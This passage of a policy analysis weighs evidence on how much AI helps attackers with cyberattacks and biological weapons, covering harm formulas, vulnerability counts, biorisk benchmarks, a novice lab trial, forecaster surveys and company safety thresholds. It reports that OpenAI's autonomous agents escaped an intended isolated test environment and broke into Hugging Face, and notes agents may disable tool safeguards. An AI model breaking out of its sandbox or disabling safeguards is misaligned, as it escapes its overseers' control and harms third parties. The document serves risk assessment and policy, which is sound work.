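These percentages would fit 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to the 11 out of 50. If so, one more success would have doubled the rate for exploiting flaws, and the order of the lower two skills means little. The gap between avoiding detection and exploiting flaws is more convincing. Other evaluators, Rodriguez and colleagues point out, pay much more attention to exploiting flaws than to avoiding detection, where this model did best. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

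That conclusion is badly out of date as a description of AI. Mozilla engineers used Anthropic's models in 2026 to find and fix 271 bugs for a single release of the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Finding flaws is only part of exploiting them, but the earlier model was weak at it, so this is a large change. The method has held up better than the scores because it was meant for repeated use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now similarly advises AI companies to describe the attacker, the stages of the attack and its likely impact, and then look for the bottlenecks where AI would help.

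### Asking for the total instead

Some critics think SaferAI should skip most of the multiplication and ask specialists directly how much damage a new AI model would do in a year. Specialists could consider everything known about the model, most of which two test scores leave out. They could also allow for people's reactions. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them. Firms that lose more money will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and the easiest victims may run out.

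These reactions can matter more than the direct effect of AI. In the worked example, yearly harm rises from $24 million to $64.8 million if nobody reacts. Suppose instead that the profits attract another 60 gangs, or that defenders reduce the chance of success at every step by a quarter, from 60% to 45%:

| What happens after AI arrives | Yearly harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | $64.8 million |
| Another 60 gangs join | $129.6 million |
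| Defenders improve | $27.3 million |
| Both | $54.7 million |

The same AI model could therefore leave harm almost unchanged or multiply it by more than five. SaferAI's published models give only the first row. Murray, Quarks and colleagues defend this as a simplification, arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but the argument doesn't account for how other criminals react.

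SaferAI's researchers accept that their models are too static, but they still prefer narrow questions, partly because specialists who give different totals may have pictured different attacks. Each link added to the model between factors would need further estimates, and bad estimates might make the result worse. A specialist who gives one total may not have thought through these reactions any better.

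Their strongest argument seems to be that a total doesn't show where the harm comes from. Someone who estimated the $64.8 million total directly couldn't know that blocking AI's help with step B was worth $21.6 million a year and blocking its help with step C was worth nothing.

The critics do have a good answer to one advantage SaferAI's researchers claim, that specialists agree more easily on narrow questions. If specialists agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and SaferAI has already made that choice for them. Agreement on the steps could then hide the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

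The critics are probably right about totals, which depend heavily on how people react. A company deciding whether to release a model should want a direct estimate, with reasons, from people who know the model well, while a company choosing which ability to test or block needs the breakdown. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use each to check the other, but they haven't yet done so, and specialists' time is scarce. Older research on expert judgement gives some support to breaking questions up, although none of it concerned AI.

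### What companies have seen

Records of real misuse provide another check. The 12,000 attempts in Google's data involve people from more than 20 countries and cover every stage of an attack. Some users researched target organisations. Others wanted more persuasive messages, help with programming or a faster way to sort through large document collections. Much of this resembles ordinary office work, which fits the finding that AI mainly added speed and scale.

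But these are records of attempts to use AI, and a request for help doesn't show that an attack followed, or that it would have failed without the help. A company also sees only what people do with its own products, so it misses anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. So the data is good evidence of where attackers want help, but weak evidence of uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report as an example of AI giving attackers meaningful assistance, which goes further than a list of requests. But a few documented cases can't show how many more attacks succeed each year because of AI.

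On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own autonomous AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal was involved. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards because it meant to keep the agents inside an isolated test environment. Carrier Management (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks.

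This is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company quickly. It is much weaker evidence about crime, since criminals don't usually have an AI company's unreleased tools or computing power. It also doesn't fit any of SaferAI's nine scenarios, which deliberately cover only misuse. A reader who treated those scenarios as a full account of AI and hacking would have missed it, although the vague heading "cyberattacks" covers it.

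The test scores in SaferAI's study are also out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study's hypothetical model may now describe current models better than its "state of the art" setting does, at least for the factors that depend on Cybench. Once real models solve every task, the scores can no longer show which model is better. SaferAI would then need harder tests and new estimates.

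### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A different counter reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of the increase comes from old records that VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub have been adding, as Help Net Security noted in June.

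According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed roughly stable. Because the number of recorded flaws has about doubled, the number of exploited flaws has about doubled too. If the share were exactly 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 670 to about 1,400. The stable share therefore doesn't show that AI has changed little for attackers.

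The direct counts show a smaller rise, though still a large one. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The figure for the whole of 2025 was 884, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). That is an increase of 54% with six weeks of the year left. (Attackers also exploit flaws from earlier years, so dividing these counts by the year's new flaws doesn't give exactly 1.4%.)

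Google's security researchers keep a much shorter list but found a similar trend. They counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, a 71% increase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) put the rise in exploits at 70% and the rise in recorded flaws at 114%.

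Most of the increase on VulnCheck's list seems to have come in the second half of the year. In August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing. That matched the data at the time, since VulnCheck had found nearly 500 in the first six months, only slightly above the 2025 rate. By mid-November the list had reached 1,363, so more than 860 were added in four and a half months, over twice the earlier pace. Attackers may have sped up after June, or VulnCheck may have added a batch of older cases. Google's count gives some support to the first explanation. Attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker averaged 11 a month in 2026 but jumped to 22 in August.

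Attackers are also moving faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An adviser at Recorded Future, quoted in Carrier Management, put the average at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. The two firms must be measuring very different things, but both report a clear fall.

It is less certain that AI is responsible. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Garrity takes this as a sign that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. He may be right, but with only 14 exploited flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to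 2.2%. VulnCheck's list also leaves out most of the flaws that attackers find themselves, since they have no reason to report them.

Defenders' discoveries can help attackers too. An AI system found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to study published fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. But the researchers describe the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

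None of these counts corresponds to a factor in SaferAI's formula. A flaw that attackers use against one firm counts the same as a flaw they use against 10,000. More exploited flaws could mean more attacks, or the same number of attacks spread over more flaws because defenders fix each one sooner. Faster exploitation should raise the chance of success against a firm that is slow to install updates, but defenders also find and fix thousands of flaws first, which should lower it. The VulnCheck figures therefore can't show whether SaferAI was right about seven of its nine scenarios.

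Data on damage would be a much better test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a numerical prediction is useful partly because it can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures show no such increase, its makers know they have to revise it. But the yearly figures are poor, because many victims don't report attacks and some never notice them. GovAI suggests also watching for AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. For example, if a fraud operation sent the same number of messages with half the staff, that would be fairly direct evidence that AI had made each attempt cheaper.

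## Biological weapons: which danger the tests measure

Researchers who model cyberattacks can check their estimates against crime figures, though these are poor. Biological attacks are too rare to provide comparable figures, so nearly all the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests, trials and expert judgement. Each of these covers a particular kind of attacker at a particular stage, but people often quote the results as if they applied to the whole subject.

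### Three kinds of attacker, three kinds of AI

The researcher David Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." The attacker might be one person or a small group, an organisation with money and staff (the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example), or a state.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain that states and small extremist cells would want different things from AI. A state already has trained scientists and would ask about the newest techniques. The added danger is that it could produce weapons on an industrial scale or make one that nobody has made before. A small extremist cell would ask much more basic questions, and the danger is that it obtains any weapon at all. Ackerman and colleagues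 think evaluators have paid too little attention to unskilled attackers, who are more likely to try, gain more from help and can still do a lot of harm.

The type of AI also varies. A chatbot gives advice. A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or proposes biological structures, and it usually takes an expert to run one. An AI agent can run such tools itself and pass results from one to the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of these systems. They could lower the barriers, so more people can do what specialists already do, or raise the ceiling of harm, so specialists can do something worse.

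Policy reports usually divide the path to an attack into broad stages: intention, idea, design, production and release. No widely used test covers all of them.

| Kind of evidence | Stages it informs | Whose ability it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Idea, design, and advice about production | The AI model's, with no user involved |
| People planning or solving problems on a computer, with and without AI | Idea, design and planning | Usually students, sometimes people with doctorates |
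| Laboratory trials | Production, in a laboratory that someone else has equipped | Novices |
| Tests of agents running biological tools | Design | The agent's, or that of whoever directs it |

Nothing in the table measures whether anybody would want to carry out an attack, or whether they could manage the release.

### What a high test score means

Knowledge tests are the most common evidence and the easiest to gather. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) includes 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is harder and more practical. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment that went wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best AI model of April 2025 scored 43.8%, according to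 TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% by May 2026.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. AI models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of the published sets, but it is hard to say what these scores imply about attacks.

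Ho and Berg point out that such tests are much more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, but one that answers them all might be a great help or might only be good at answering questions. Low scores were reassuring for several years. Models now score high, which isn't a clear reason for alarm.

Other tests were often too poorly described to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, the limit for "significant additional risk" was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the limit was 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field, but disclosing the top of a scale seems unlikely to help a terrorist. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight companies (xAI,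 Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

The companies' tests also barely covered hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics care about most. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out either. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions to a new model in May 2025. This seems right, since weak tests are not evidence that the models were safe.

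*The WMDP Benchmark* gives three reasons for still testing knowledge. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of an obstacle in future. Some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles that remain. And knowing about a more dangerous weapon raises the expected harm even if building it stays just as hard.

### Putting the attacker into the questions

Ackerman and colleagues would keep question sets but build them differently. They find three faults in the existing ones.

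They first object that the questions are unconnected. Suppose two models each answer 25% of a large set correctly. If one gets scattered facts right and the other gets the questions that together explain how to complete one step towards a weapon, the second is far more dangerous despite having the same score. Existing sets also ignore differences in skill between attackers, and they leave out parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as choosing a target or avoiding attention. In the team's earlier experiments, which it says it can't describe for security reasons, AI models gave a good deal of help with those parts.

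Their framework therefore starts from the attack and works down through five levels:

- categories, the broad activities involved, such as production
- elements, the parts of each activity
- tasks, the specific jobs within each part
- queries, what an attacker would need to find out to do a job
- prompts, the exact words typed into the AI model

An evaluator can trace each prompt back to the task it serves to see where in the chain a model helps most, and whom it helps. Ackerman and colleagues also count only uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what ordinary search tools provide.

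The 2025 paper describes only the structure, and only for bacteria, so it has no results for any AI model. The questions that would help an unskilled attacker are often the same ones a curious student would ask. A developer could respond to a bad score by making its model refuse those questions, but many of the people refused would be students. As far as the team knows, none of its members has planned a biological attack, so their idea of what an attacker would ask comes from past cases and reasoning.

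### People with and without AI

Testing a model alone can't show how much it would help a person. Early studies that involved people were small. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four of them. In a 2023 exercise, three groups of three or four students used chatbots to plan an attack. The organisers concluded that AI would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant gain from using AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for one model but didn't give enough detail to judge that result. The same contractor worked on three of the four studies.

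More recent results on computer-based tasks are much clearer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy with AI was only about three and a half times as high. The gain was largest on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On one set of long-answer virology questions, novices without AI did about as well as those with it.

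Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times. That is above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score on their own. Some of the gap may be because the novices used older models. But it also suggests that people miss much of the information a model could give them, because they ask the wrong question or don't recognise the right answer.

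### The laboratory trial of 2025

All of this concerns work on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large laboratory study, run by the non-profit Active Site. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, was one of the study's two funders but had no authority over its design.

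The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless stand-ins and together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions. They could make unlimited attempts, and many of the items in their inventory were irrelevant. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

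The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What outside forecasters expected for all three | 27% | 12% |
| What the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it did find signs that AI helped them make progress. People with AI completed the easiest core task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less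 weight than the main result.

So few people completed the core tasks that luck could have greatly affected the results. If two more people with AI had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI had no large effect, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

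It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates how much AI would help a real attacker. The participants had a free laboratory, ready supplies and no reason to hide. They did each task separately and never had to combine them into one project. All this made their work easier than a real attacker's. But a determined attacker might spend far longer than eight weeks and could practise with the AI, whereas two in five of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

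The same author stresses that the trial tested one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. Nobody has run a comparable trial with teams of experts trying to develop something new, which would be much harder to organise and to do responsibly. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one well-known set of biology questions, so money isn't the main obstacle. But the trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were working.

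### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits that view, since a video can show careful handling.

A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates it. The joint SecureBio and RAND project went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one core task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to pick the right components from a supplied list, which they could do on a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who got this far had chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded at the bench, so the bench work looked like the bottleneck.

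According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had ordered the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right components and a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. Much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that needed no manual skill.

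If better advice had led all 60 people to start the lab work with the right plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans agree that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right plan. They also found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

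The barrier that the trial measured therefore came partly from the weakness of mid-2025 AI models, and that part has probably shrunk. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. Although the trial is good evidence about the models it tested, it is rather poor evidence about those in use at the end of 2026.

### From a trial result to an epidemic

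Even if a later trial found a large gain, someone would still have to work out how much more likely an epidemic had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, attempts this for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. (Righetti also co-authored the earlier trial.) State programmes and weapons that don't spread from person to person would need separate models.

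The model resembles SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks:

yearly chance of an epidemic = people × share able to make the virus × share not stopped × share who try that year × chance that the attack spreads

A sixth number, the deaths if it spreads, turns this into expected harm. Righetti connects the formula to a test by defining in advance a result that would count as dangerous. A randomised trial would have to find that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of moderate complexity, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The trial result then feeds directly into the formula's second factor.

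These are Righetti's rough central estimates, without and with such an AI. The last column is the product of the others, so it covers every attempt, including those that would be stopped.

| Group | People | Able to make the virus | Would try, per million able people per year | Attempts per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 9 → 18 |
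| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 6 → 132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 2 → 40 |

With AI, graduates who are not specialists make about 70% of the attempts, because they far outnumber the trained biologists who make more than half of the attempts without it. A developer who accepted these figures would worry less about a biologist's questions than about a model that teaches beginners.

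Righetti estimates that each attack that isn't stopped has about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill around 2.5 million people. In the full simulation, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find new and more dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

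Righetti's 90% intervals for the yearly chance are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These are close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

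The weakest assumption is probably the share of people who would try. An estimate of 0.03 per million means that about one capable graduate in 33 million makes an attempt each year. No trial can measure that share, and there have been too few attacks to estimate it reliably. The result is directly proportional to it. If the true shares were a tenth of Righetti's, the 1.0% would become 0.1%, even if every laboratory result stayed the same.

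Experts disagree about this number more than they do about the biology. Manheim told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to do it and are busy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people who have so far lacked only the ability. Righetti's model also assumes that AI doubles the share of non-specialists who try. This is plausible, since people attempt what they think they can do, but it is also a guess.

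The 2025 trial is relevant to the other half of the calculation. A rough estimate from its counts puts the largest plausible gain on the core tasks at about 7 percentage points, below the 10 that Righetti's scenario requires. The tasks were also simpler than making the virus in the scenario. So the AI models of mid-2025 had probably not reached this threshold, and the 1.0% was not an estimate of the risk they posed.

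### What the forecasters said

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of a larger group, made up of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They estimated in one step the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

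| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several virologist teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a moderately complex virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most of those surveyed didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that a model available in April 2025 already did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5% a year.

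But the middle two rows don't fit together well. It would be much more frightening if half of all non-experts could really make a virus than if AI scored high on a troubleshooting test, but the median for the first is slightly lower. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise. The experts may also have treated the test score as a sign of many other abilities that AI would have by then, which made more sense when they expected that score in the 2030s.

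A later survey gives some reason for doubt. The institute asked 77 people, about two in five of them superforecasters and the rest specialists, to predict the outcome of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the results. AI had passed the virology test by then, but the group's median for a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the two groups were mostly different people and the later one was also counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Even so, the test result doesn't seem to have raised estimates of the risk fivefold.

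Virologists made the worst predictions. Their median prediction was that 40% of people with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Of the 65 people who answered again after hearing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

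That is a small change for a surprising result, but it is consistent with their answer to another question. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk. Skill is one factor among several, and their definition of an outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, which AI help for terrorists would hardly affect.

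The last row of the table is the most useful for policy. The median expert thought two safeguards together would remove nearly all of the added risk: strict protection of AI models, including a requirement that the most capable ones not be freely downloadable, and screening by the companies that make synthetic DNA.

### Thin evidence or real assistance

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found the threat models speculative and the experiments immature. They concluded that existing chatbots and biological design tools posed no immediate risk. They argued that information was only an early part of the chain, and that no study had connected better information to success at the later stages.

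Within a year, other researchers were reaching the opposite conclusion. Chin cites *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a paper by Roger Brent and T. Greg McKelvey Jr. of RAND. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of one virus-building task. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading models could reliably write laboratory instructions for such work.

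These findings conflict less than they seem to. Peppin and colleagues asked whether AI gave people more than the internet did, using models from 2023 and early 2024. The RAND scientists showed that a later model could give correct and useful help when someone who understood the subject asked for it. Only the trial tested whether novices could turn such help into a result, and it found that in mid-2025 most could not, partly because the advice they got was wrong. Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was thin, but their conclusion about risk applied to models that few people still use.

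Some sceptics argue instead from the number of steps an attack requires. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (2026), notes that an attacker with a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps would complete all seven less than 1% of the time, so help with a few of them leaves an unskilled attacker almost certain to fail.

The arithmetic is correct, but it also means that AI help with only some of the steps could multiply the chance of success. If AI raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. The attacker would still probably fail, but would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. The 4.6% can reassure someone worried about a particular extremist, but a government has to consider everyone who might try, so it should care more about the nearly sixfold increase. An attacker who can repeat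 a failed step, as the participants in the trial could, also has better odds than these figures, which assume one try at each step.

### Agents that run the tools

The research so far mostly concerns a person asking a chatbot for advice. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that studying this is no longer enough, because AI agents can increasingly operate biological design tools. The brief draws on experts at AI companies and elsewhere and reports no experiments of its own. It cites a RAND assessment from June, which found that agents could already choose suitable biological tools and carry out initial tasks with them.

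The difficulty of using design tools has been a safeguard of sorts. A user had to know which tool suited the problem, prepare the data, write some code and interpret the output. An agent might do all of that for someone who could do none of it. Novices could then get help from design tools, which now mainly help experts, as well as from chatbots. An agent could also save an expert months of trial and error, or use published papers to rebuild a tool that its makers had restricted.

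Design tools have also improved. Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August that AI had helped compose complete working genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Peppin and colleagues had described such tools as brittle. Experts with laboratories did the work for a legitimate purpose, so it is some evidence of the maximum harm these tools could enable, but no evidence of what novices could do with them.

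The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test agents and biological tools together, since each may look harmless alone. It also warns that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. Both points are sensible, but such a test would again end with a design on a computer. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has by itself started a weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen.

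SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026) observes that physical work also makes a dangerous level of ability harder to define in biology than in hacking. SecureBio expects the danger to grow along a spectrum, without a single threshold. It tracks the trend with an index that combines several test scores and has been rising. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because they refuse more questions.

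A reader of that post asked how anyone would prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, not just better at tests. Only further trials could answer that. METR's author suggests running them about every six months, with new designs for experts.

Governments have acted before this question is settled. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* (2026). Screening orders works at the production stage, so it can stop an attacker whether the advice came from a chatbot, an agent or a textbook. It would do much less against a state, which could make its own DNA.

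## How company policies and laws use the categories

Most of the large AI companies turn a category such as "biological weapons" into a rule about when to act. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must add safeguards, and choose tests that indicate whether a model has reached it. They publish these rules in documents usually called safety frameworks.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

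One of the tests is a set of questions about biological risk, on which a score of 80% indicates High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It had refused to answer some of the questions, though, and a refusal can hide knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 85.0%. On that basis the model passed the High mark in three of four evaluations. (The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also cover laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in virology.)

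The main safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-6 is a restriction on who can use it. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses only 9.4% of the risky questions, while Astra refuses 29.2%. OpenAI therefore supplies it only to organisations that can show a legitimate life-sciences purpose and control who logs in. A qualified person must also review the results before they inform an experiment or a publication.

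The test is only loosely connected to the threshold, since it is another knowledge test with no novice involved. The 80% mark doesn't show that a novice could do more with a model that scores 81% than with one that scores 79%. The safeguard fits the threshold better, since a malicious novice is unlikely to run an approved laboratory. It would do much less against a scientist who already works in one, but the High threshold describes a different attacker.

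### Four thresholds for one danger

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all contain thresholds for biological weapons. Each specifies some details that a catalogue entry omits.

| | OpenAI: Tier 2 (same wording as High) | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
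|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Novice actors" with a basic relevant background | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Blank | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI |
| Steps | Creating a known threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon, then deploying it | Everything from designing the agent to spreading it | Left to "reference scenarios" |
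| Harm | Blank | "Catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Severe scale" |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to a threat model. It identifies the bottleneck as expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of those specialists. Anthropic rewrote this definition in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind.

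OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify what share of novices must be enabled, and this gap matters more than the missing harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Applied to the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that is the difference between 2,000 people and 20 million. Righetti's proposal, an extra 10% of graduates, would specify the share.

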